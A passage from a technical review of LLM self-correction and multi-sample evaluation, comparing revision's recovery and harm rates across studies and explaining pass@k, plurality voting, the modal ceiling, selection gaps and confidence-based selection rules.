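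The weak point is the assumption of constant rates. Their theory starts with separate rates for each question, and the average over a benchmark can drift as the easier errors disappear. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of repairing each of half its wrong answers in any round, and can never repair the other half. The average recovery rate is 35% in the first round but falls to 16% in the second, because most of the remaining errors can't be repaired. An oracle would then repair only half of the errors, however many rounds it ran. Forecasts more than a round or two ahead should use rates measured again at each round.

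Accuracy often levels off early when models revise their answers repeatedly. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compares free-form with multiple-choice answers over five rounds, and most of its accuracy curves stay nearly flat after the first revision. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice mathematics and found almost no gain after the first.

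### Repairs that come from answering again

A positive recovery rate doesn't show that the model found a mistake. Imagine a model that ignores its first answer and solves the problem afresh, with probability $a$ of getting this particular question right each time. It repairs a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $1-a$, so its expected gain is

$$(1-a)\,a - a\,(1-a) = 0$$

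If $a$ is 60%, the model goes from wrong to right 24% of the time and from right to wrong just as often. Someone who read only the transcripts with repaired answers would often see the model seem to correct itself.

Tao and colleagues again used resampling as the matching control, this time with no oracle. They compared it with revision in their five models, repeating each run ten times. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, revision and resampling were statistically indistinguishable for four models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9% when revising and 82.9% when resampling. On 250 questions about the order of events, the same model scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when resampling. That gain is statistically significant, although they report that no model gained significantly. Revision made all five models worse at guessing the star rating of a film review.

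People working under the same two-pass protocol improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematics questions, so useful revision was possible. The models also had some ability to detect their errors, since they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. But at 80% accuracy, the recovery rate has to be four times the harm rate to keep accuracy unchanged, and at 95% it has to be 19 times. Many of the wrong answers the models changed also stayed wrong.

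### Revision across 82 settings

Zhang's study, the broadest count so far, covers 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which has 2,246 questions about whether stated correlations support a causal claim. The study includes 82 of the 87 possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model went through one round of intrinsic self-correction.

| Benchmark | Settings | Accuracy fell | Fell by more than 1 point | Rose by more than 1 point |
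|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

Accuracy changed by one percentage point or less in more than half of the settings. The large changes went in both directions, and some of them probably have little to do with reasoning. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, which is worse than random guessing. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. Three other models start at exactly 84.77% on that benchmark, presumably because each gives the same answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder could have made most of its gain by giving the more common answer more often.

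Zhang gives the full transition counts for six of the settings. Five are below, with the highest harm rate at which revision would have broken even. (The sixth is Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which repaired more answers than it had right at first and so would have gained at any harm rate.)

| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled | $R$ | $H$ | Break-even $H$ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
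| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | 20.1% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 | 49 | 26.5% | 3.4% | 14.8% | +7.3 |

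On BoolQ, revision raised Olmo's accuracy but lowered Llama's, even though Llama repaired a larger share of its errors. Llama's harm rate would have had to be about one percentage point lower for revision to improve its accuracy.

Zhang also compared five wordings of the request to reconsider an answer on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same first answers for each wording. The neutral instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The stronger the push to switch, the more the spoiled answers outnumbered the repaired ones. Results from a single prompt therefore reflect its wording as much as the model.

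#### Letting a gate decide

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could revise only where revision is likely to help. Zhang trained a classifier, called a gate, to make this choice from the first answer alone. The gate uses signals such as the model's token probabilities and whether the answer is in the right format. Training it requires held-out labelled questions.

A gate has to beat two baselines: always keeping the first answer and always revising it. Its gain over always keeping is the number of repairs it lets through minus the spoiled answers it lets through. Its gain over always revising is the number of spoiled answers it prevents minus the repairs it blocks.

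On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% when it kept every answer, 43.0% when it revised every answer and 43.6% with the gate. Nearly all of the gain over keeping every answer therefore came from revision. If Zhang's summaries cover the same questions, the gate blocked only 20 of the 44 spoiled answers and lost 12 of the 381 repairs, a net benefit of eight questions.

Gating worked better for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where always keeping the first answer scored 80.8%, always revising scored 72.3% and the gate scored 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at the initial 56.1%, while always revising raised it to 83.7%. The gate helped most on BoolQ, where always revising usually lowered accuracy. Among settings with a working gate, it beat both baselines in 19 of 25 on BoolQ, compared with 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

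Zhang calls these gating results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the training and test questions were separate in every case. Zhang could recompute the first and revised accuracies from the original paired answers in only two of the 82 settings.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. The clearest example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x3" and must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding such an assignment takes search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

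They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after revision, and an asterisk marks the gains they report as statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
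|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 234 | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answer | about 500 | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 400 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 200 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |

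(Mistral Large is version 2512 and Gemini Flash Lite is version 3.1. Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

All five models gained accuracy on SAT because their second attempts repaired more assignments than they spoiled. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74% of its wrong assignments and spoiled none of its right ones. Mistral had the highest harm rate, but it spoiled only 6% of its right assignments.

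On HLE, the same models had small gains and very high harm rates. Stav and colleagues report spoiled answers as a share of all questions, which is only 8.5% for Claude because it had just 22 right answers to begin with. Revision spoiled 17 of those 22, a harm rate of 77%. Accuracy still rose because revision also repaired 22 of the 178 wrong answers. Revision with these rates is close to drawing a new answer each time, and it would greatly lower the accuracy of a model that started with a high one.

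Results in three word games were also mixed, with only 5 of the 15 pairings of model and game improving significantly. In Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time and scored lower.

To test whether ease of checking explains the pattern, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the 23 BBEH tasks. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how easy an answer was to verify and 0.54 with how much reasoning the task needed. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendation lost 4.3.

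Two features of the design could make the gains from self-correction look larger than they are. For BBEH, the first prompt asked for a short answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the step-by-step reasoning. Stav and colleagues also compared a single answer with a procedure that calls the model twice for SAT and the word games and three times for BBEH and HLE. Using the same number of calls for independent attempts might have worked as well.

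SAT is also a task where a deployed system needs self-correction least, because a few lines of code can check an assignment without error. The result is still good evidence that a model can use its own check when checking is easy.

### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to repair?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li gave three models 500 of the longer GSM8K problems and asked each to recheck its wrong answers.

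| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Repaired | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% | 22–37% |

The DeepSeek figure is based on 30 errors. Three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and its interval contains all of GPT-3.5's. Three models, two of them long out of date, are also too few to establish a trend.

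Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which a second look doesn't fix, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips. To support this, Li had each model classify its own mistakes. DeepSeek classified 44% of its mistakes as setup, 33% as logic and 22% as calculation. These percentages are probably based on about nine errors, because four, three and two out of nine give these figures when rounded, whereas no whole number out of 30 gives 44%.

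Other studies disagree on whether more accurate models repair more errors. When Tao and colleagues told models which answers were wrong, the most accurate one, DeepSeek-R1, repaired the most. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired all of its few SAT errors but only 9% of its errors on open-answer BBEH, the lowest rate of the five models. The hypothesis could still be true for some kinds of problem.

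Li used the answer key to select only wrong answers for revision, so the test gives no harm rate, the share of right answers that revision spoils. Without that rate, we can't tell whether revision would have helped any of the three models, but we can calculate the break-even point. DeepSeek repaired 5 answers and had 470 right ones, so a harm rate above 1.1% would have wiped out the benefit. For GPT-3.5 the limit was 13.6%. A stronger model therefore has less to gain from revision, even if its errors are no harder to repair.

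### "Models cannot self-correct" and "it depends on the task"

The first of these positions goes back to Huang and colleagues in 2023. Tao and colleagues give a theoretical argument for it, which is that a model given no new information cannot become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own. The argument fits their comparison with fresh answers, the losses on BoolQ and the flat curves after the first round.

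The claim that models cannot improve their answers without outside feedback is too strong as a general rule. The clauses of a SAT problem determine which assignments are right, so the model already has all the information it needs. It lacks computation, and a second pass provides more. This is how four models could gain between 14 and 30 points on SAT without any outside feedback.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the early literature, is the usual source for the second position. It found no successful self-correction from a model's own prompted feedback on general tasks, but made an exception for tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that split into parts. SAT fits that description, and the link between gains and ease of checking on BBEH is consistent with it. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet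 4.5 on repairing their own programs in response to feedback, and similarly found that recovery depends mostly on the task.

The task doesn't explain all of the variation, since Zhang's results on the same Corr2Cause questions range from a loss of 41 points to a gain of 28. Where an error appears also matters. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted the same wrong claim either in the model's own reasoning or in a message that appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was in a message, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the effect was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Each combination had only 30 cases. The effect on accuracy is likely to be smaller, because models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error.

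The evidence so far favours the second position, provided that "task" includes the prompt, the model and the starting accuracy. There is little evidence on the strongest models. Tao and colleagues found small losses on their mathematics questions for two newer models, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained on SAT and slightly on BBEH. None of these studies measures recovery and harm rates under plain revision for the frontier models of late 2026. To gain accuracy on a benchmark where it starts at 98%, such a model would have to repair wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

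## Whether a correct answer is found and whether it is returned

A system that samples many answers and returns one fails if none of the answers is correct, or if at least one is correct but the selection rule returns a wrong one. Pass@k counts only the first kind of failure. If the five attempts at the pencil question are 69, 9, 19, 9 and 79, the question counts as solved under pass@5 even if the user receives 69.

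Pass@k is therefore the accuracy of a system that uses an oracle to select its final answer from k attempts. The selection gap is pass@k minus the accuracy of the answers that the real system returns from the same k attempts.

### Estimating both numbers from the same attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to sample k attempts and see whether any is correct, but this gives only a yes or a no for each question. It is better to sample a larger number, n, count the correct attempts, c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k contain at least one of them. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 to score models that write code:

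$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all groups of k attempts, and the numerator counts those with no correct answer. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. For the pencil question, n is 5 and c is 2. There are ten groups of three, and only one (69, 19 and 79) has no correct answer, so pass@3 is 0.9.

The estimator above is correct on average as long as the attempts are independent. Using the observed success rate c/n directly, here 0.4, gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. For k above 1, this method gives estimates that are too low on average, because chance errors in c/n don't cancel out when 1 − c/n is raised to the power k.

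The same pool also gives an estimate for plurality voting. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, hold a vote in every group of k attempts and average the results:

$$\text{Maj@}k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{S}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{r \in M(S)\}}{|M(S)|}$$

Here S is a group of k attempts, M(S) is the set of answers that share first place in S, and r is the correct answer. If r ties for first place with one other answer, the group scores one half, the average score from breaking the tie at random.

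Of the ten groups of three, three contain both 9s, so the vote returns 9 and scores 1. Six contain one 9 and two different wrong answers, a three-way tie that scores one third. The last group has no 9 and scores 0. The total is 3 + 6 × 1/3 = 5 out of 10.

| Attempts in the group, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plurality vote | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
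| Selection gap | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Going from one attempt to two raises pass@k by 30 points but does not change the vote's accuracy. The vote's accuracy stays the same on any question because two attempts either agree or tie, and a random choice between two tied attempts is no more likely to be correct than a single attempt.

Ties are common in small groups, so the rule for counting them affects the vote's score. At k = 3, the score would be 0.9 if every tie counted as a success and 0.3 if every tie counted as a failure.

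Haffoudhi and colleagues used ten attempts per question, few enough for a program to go through every group. With 80 attempts there are about 10²³ groups of 40, so Hariri and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random draws instead. When k is close to n, the groups are nearly identical and averaging over them removes little noise, so an evaluator should sample many more attempts than the largest k to be reported. The evaluator should also save the answers themselves, because a log of right and wrong marks is enough to compute pass@k but not to take a vote.

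### Two questions with the same pass@10

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 30% of the time. On the common-error question, it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, and the other 25% of its answers are wrong ones that hardly ever repeat. On the scattered-error question, it gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time.

Pass@k depends only on the 30% chance that an attempt is correct, so it is the same for both. At ten attempts it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. We calculated the voting figures below ourselves, breaking ties at random.

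| Attempts | pass@k, either question | Vote, common error | Vote, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 43% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% | 57% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 13% | 92% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% | over 99% |

As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. On the common-error question, the wrong answer's 45% eventually beats the correct answer's 30% for certain. On the scattered-error question, 30% is enough to win because no rival has more than 10%. (The small rise to 33% on the common-error question comes from the rare answers, which take a quarter of single attempts but almost never win a vote of five.)

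*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's most common answer is wrong. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, generated 128 solutions to a competition problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer is 1/576, and 45 solutions reached it. Another 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. By the estimator above, pass@10 on this problem is 98.9%, yet a vote over all 128 solutions returns 576. More sampling would make that result more certain, because the model makes this mistake more often than not.

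### The modal ceiling

The same argument applies to every question in a benchmark. With enough attempts, the vote returns the model's most common answer, or mode. The accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of questions whose mode is correct. For $Q$ questions, with mode $a_q^*$ and correct answer $r_q$,

$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}\{a_q^* = r_q\}$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this limit in *When More Sampling Hurts* and call it the modal ceiling. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, since changing any of these can change which answer is most common, but it does not depend on the number of attempts.

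How voting accuracy approaches its limit as attempts increase depends on the mix of questions. Three benchmarks could be built only from the two kinds of question above, each with a single-attempt accuracy of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If 80% of the questions have scattered errors, voting accuracy rises to 52% at ten attempts and 76% at 40, then levels off at about 80%. If 50% have scattered errors, it rises to 53% at 40 attempts, then falls back towards 50%. If only 20% have scattered errors, it reaches 35% at five attempts, then falls to 29% at 40 and 23% at 100, approaching 20%.

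"Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading word. On the half-and-half benchmark, a vote over 40 attempts is more accurate than the ceiling, and on the last benchmark even a single attempt is. The modal ceiling is the value that voting approaches, from above or below, and the best number of attempts may be a small one. (Finding that number takes labelled questions, so it has to be chosen on held-out data.)

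#### How many attempts a vote needs

Bay and Yearick recommend stopping after a few dozen attempts. As a guide, they use the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This equals the number of distinct answers when all are equally likely and is smaller when a few dominate. It is about 3.4 for the common-error question and 6.25 for the scattered-error question.

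This is a rough guide at best. The scattered-error question has about six effective answers, but the vote is right only 57% of the time at ten attempts. The gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers matters more. If they are 31% and 30%, it takes about 16,500 attempts for the more probable answer to be ahead 95% of the time. For such a question, no one will reach the modal ceiling, and the vote remains close to a random choice between the two.

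### Selection gaps in released logs

Bay and Yearick measured the gap on attempts that other researchers had published. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last is from Hariri and colleagues, who pooled 120 problems from four mathematics competitions held in 2024 and 2025. All figures are percentages except the number of attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Attempts per question | Single attempt | pass@k | Vote | Selection gap |
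|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27 | 88 | 45 | 43 |
| Competition problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80 | 75.56 | 91.67 | 78.33 | 13.34 |

The gap between finding a correct answer and returning it is widest for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it found a correct answer at least once in 256 attempts for 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%. Choosing the most common answer was already nearly that accurate after 64 attempts, so the other 192 attempts per problem barely improved its accuracy.

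Voting still helped there, raising accuracy from 27% to 45%. The correct answer appeared in more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 points of voting accuracy came from problems like the scattered-error question, where the correct answer appeared in a minority of attempts but more often than any other answer.

The title *When More Sampling Hurts* is accurate for individual questions. When the model's most likely answer is wrong but it can still produce the correct one, pass@k approaches 100% and voting accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows. But average accuracy on MATH-500 flattened and did not fall. Slow gains on some questions can offset losses on others, so a flat average doesn't show that sampling has stopped changing the answers.

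The Qwen3 row is more relevant to current models. Its pass@80 is 16.1 points above its single-attempt accuracy, while the gain from voting is 2.8 points. The model found a correct answer to 110 of the 120 problems, and the vote returned a correct answer for 94.

A different selection rule could do better or worse than the vote. When Hariri and colleagues selected the response with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of model confidence, the accuracy of the returned answers fell to 65.83% with 80 attempts, even though the extra attempts raised pass@k.

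Gaps of this size also appear on newer problems. The next table covers 186 problems from five competitions in 2025 and 2026, again with 80 attempts per problem. The selection rule here is Qwen3.6, used as a judge without reference answers.

| Model | pass@80 | Selected by the judge | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.62% | 86.56% | 8.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 72.58% | 58.06% | 14.52 |
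| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.94% | 75.81% | 16.13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 93.55% | 81.72% | 11.83 |

Medium effort comes within two points of high effort on pass@80 but is almost six points behind in the accuracy of the answers returned. Someone who compared the two settings only on pass@80 would see little reason to choose high effort.

The gap between the selected answer's accuracy and pass@k can also widen as the pool grows. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge its own programs in pairs on a set of recent coding problems. Going from 8 programs to 128 modestly improved the selected program's accuracy, but the gap grew from roughly 5 points to 11.

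#### Training can raise one number and not the other

Haffoudhi and colleagues found a case in which voting added nothing. Their task was to decide which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" is the planet, the element or the singer. They trained small models in two ways and tested them on subjects absent from the training data, with ten attempts per name.

In models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, pass@k rose with the number of attempts. But the correct choice was rarely the most common one when the first attempt had missed it, and voting was no more accurate than a single attempt. In models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, voting accuracy rose along with pass@k. A rising pass@k is therefore not enough to establish that voting improves accuracy.

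Their figures also cover only names whose correct entry was on the shortlist given to the model. This is reasonable for studying selection, but a deployed system also fails on the other names, so end-to-end accuracy has to include them.

### From "at least one correct" to "all correct"

Pass@k treats a question the model solves once in 80 attempts the same as one it solves every time. Hariri and colleagues propose reporting the whole range between these cases, which they call the discovery–stability profile. For each threshold $t$ from 1 to $k$, it gives the share of questions on which at least $t$ of $k$ attempts are correct. If $p_q$ is the probability that one attempt at question $q$ is correct,

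$$S_{k,t} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{j=t}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p_q^{\,j}(1-p_q)^{k-j}$$

The inner sum is the chance that at least $t$ of $k$ independent attempts are correct. At $t = 1$ the profile is pass@k. At $t = k$ it is the share of questions on which every attempt is correct, often written pass^k.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know $p_q$, so they count groups of attempts as before. Of the ten groups of three attempts at the pencil question, nine have at least one correct answer, three have at least two, and none has three. The profile for k = 3 is therefore 0.9, 0.3 and 0.

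The average of these numbers is 0.4, which equals the single-attempt accuracy, and this equality holds for every k. The value at $t = 2$, where the correct answer has an outright majority, is a lower bound on voting accuracy. Voting accuracy is 0.5 here, because the correct answer can also win without a majority when the wrong answers disagree.

A profile can distinguish between models that have the same single-attempt accuracy. Suppose one model has a 75% chance of solving each question, while another always solves 75% of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a single-attempt accuracy of 75%. With 80 attempts per question, the first has a pass@80 of almost 100% and an all-correct share of almost zero, while the second has 75% for both. Voting raises the first model's accuracy to nearly 100% but doesn't change the second's.

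Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking falls between these extremes. It solved 52 of the 120 competition problems (43.33%) on all 80 attempts, 10 on none, and the remaining 58 on only some. Voting always returns the correct answer when every attempt is correct, so its 94 successes consist of those 52 problems and 42 of the 58.

Across the 20 model configurations that Hariri and colleagues ran on these problems, the median pass@k rose from 56.49% with one attempt to 82.08% with 80, while the median all-correct share fell to 15.00%. Both figures describe the same responses, so reporting only one could make the models look either very capable or very erratic.

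The spread is even wider on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge in many fields. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 45.03% of its individual answers right on 3,600 of the questions. Its pass@80 was 81.94%, and its all-correct share was 9.47%.

That pass@80 is hard to interpret. Many of the questions have ten options, and random guessing would find the correct one at least once in 80 tries 99.98% of the time. The model never gave the correct answer to 650 of the questions, far more than random guessing would miss, which suggests that it repeats the same errors. A high pass@k on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of knowledge because guessing can produce it, and an oracle gain is weak evidence of self-correction for the same reason.

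"Never" also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail all 80 about one time in five.

### The gap at the frontier

The strongest models still do better with several attempts than with one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on complex command-line tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, it has 66 tasks in areas such as software, science, security and machine learning. The Terminal-Bench developers removed tasks that earlier models had saturated and adjusted the time and computing power allowed for the rest.

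Buvanesh and colleagues found from the benchmark's leaderboard results that pass@5 is higher than pass@1 by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, or about 9 and 14 of the 66 tasks. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% on this benchmark, so its pass@5 would be about 71% if the two figures come from comparable runs.

Newer models score higher on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis reports 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest in its ranking. These scores are not comparable with an older model's pass@5, which could easily be higher even if the older model is worse. The larger gain for Fable 5.1 also does not show that it is the better model, because this kind of gain is largest when a model succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others.

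An agent on such a task can often test part of its own work, but only the evaluator has the tests that decide the score. Five attempts would therefore deliver the extra 13 or 21 points only if the system could identify a successful attempt about as reliably as those tests do.

Errors in the tests matter more for pass@k than for a single attempt. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, independently each time. For a task the model can't do, the chance of at least one false success is 2% with one attempt, 9.6% with five and 87% with 100. It therefore helps to note which version of a benchmark a result comes from. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated verifiers.

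### When to report pass@k

Pass@k is the right measure of accuracy when a sound checker is available at inference. Examples are formal proofs, programs with thorough tests that the system can run, and hacking attempts, where the target shows whether the attack worked. In these cases the accuracy the system delivers is pass@k, and more attempts keep helping until they cost too much.

A person can sometimes be the checker. If a tool suggests five titles and the user picks one, the tool only has to include a good one. This is not enough for five answers to a medical question, because a user who could pick out the correct one would rarely need to ask.

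Even without a checker, pass@k, like other oracle results, is useful as an upper bound on the accuracy of selecting one of the attempts. For the Qwen3 model above, a perfect selection rule could add at most 13.3 points to the vote's accuracy. The remaining 8.3 points of error come from problems for which no attempt was correct, and only better or more attempts would help with those. The bound doesn't apply to methods that combine several attempts into a new answer, which may not appear in any of the attempts.

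The all-correct share, the fraction of tasks a system gets right on every run, may be closer to what matters to people who will use the system repeatedly and can't check its work. An agent that processes each invoice correctly in at least one of five runs has a pass@5 of 100%, but it is of little use to an accountant who can't tell which run was correct.

When a system must return one answer and has no verifier, the main reported result should be the accuracy of that answer. Pass@k can be reported alongside it, computed from the same attempts at the same k. Comparing one method's pass@k with the accuracy of another method's returned answers gives only the first method an oracle.

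## Choosing among sampled answers without labels

A plurality vote uses only each attempt's final answer. It ignores the reasoning and the probabilities the model computed while writing, either of which might help tell right attempts from wrong ones. Many newer selection rules turn this information into a reference-free score for each attempt. Some return the highest-scoring attempt, and others use the scores to weight the vote. To be worth using, such a rule should return more correct answers than a plain vote over the same attempts.

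### Scores from the model's own probabilities

The cheapest score is the probability that the model gave to its own text. For an attempt $y$ of $T$ tokens at question $x$, the sequence log-probability $L$ and the mean token log-probability $\bar L$ are

$$L(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \bar L(y)=\frac{L(y)}{T}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so long attempts tend to have lower sums. Dividing by the length removes this penalty, but it can favour attempts padded with predictable text. Suppose one attempt has 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, and another has 2,000 with an average of −0.2. Their sums are −300 and −400, so the sum picks the first attempt and the mean picks the second. Neither score needs extra model calls if the system saves the probabilities as it generates.

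Hariri and colleagues tried both rules on their 120 competition problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. With 80 attempts per problem, choosing the attempt with the highest sequence log-probability gave the right answer to 93 problems, one fewer than the vote. Choosing the one with the highest mean gave the right answer to only 79. This second rule did worse with more attempts. Its accuracy fell from 75.56% with one attempt to 65.83% with 80, almost ten points below what picking one of the 80 at random would have achieved.

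DeepConf, the early-stopping method described earlier, uses a related score called confidence. If $v_{t,1},\dots,v_{t,K}$ are the $K$ likeliest tokens at step $t$, the confidence at that step is

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(v_{t,j}\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$c_t$ is 0.69 when two candidates have probabilities of 50% each, and 2.31 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Kong and colleagues compute self-certainty as the average of $c_t$ over the whole attempt.

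Returning the attempt with the highest self-certainty out of 64 gave lower accuracy than a single attempt in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 76.5% to 68.0%, for GPT-OSS-20B on the HMMT 2025 competition. The exception was a small DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench, whose accuracy rose from 47.8% to 54.9%.

### Why the top score can belong to an error

A score can be informative on average and still make selection worse. Suppose a model gets a question right in 75% of its attempts. Right attempts always score 8. Wrong attempts usually score 5, but one in ten contains a convincing mistake and scores 10. A right attempt therefore scores higher than a wrong one 90% of the time.

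A system that returns the top-scoring attempt succeeds unless at least one attempt scores 10 or all of them score 5. Each attempt has a 0.975 probability of not scoring 10 and a 0.225 probability of being wrong and scoring 5, so the accuracy with $k$ attempts is $0.975^k-0.225^k$.

| Attempts | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top-scoring attempt | 75% | 92% | 78% | 60% | 13% |

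The first few extra attempts help because a correct attempt outscores most wrong ones. After that, each new attempt mainly adds another chance of drawing a wrong answer that scores 10. A pool of 80 contains two such answers on average, and the rule returns one of them. A plain vote on the same pool would almost certainly return the correct answer.

An early study of imperfect checking found a related limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of tests. If a share $a$ of a model's programs for a task are correct, all of those pass, and each wrong program passes with probability $f$, then the accuracy with unlimited retries is

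$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)f}$$

With $f$ = 5%, this limit is 69% for a task the model solves 10% of the time and 17% for one it solves 1% of the time. Weaker models therefore had lower limits, and some could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each accepted wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free.

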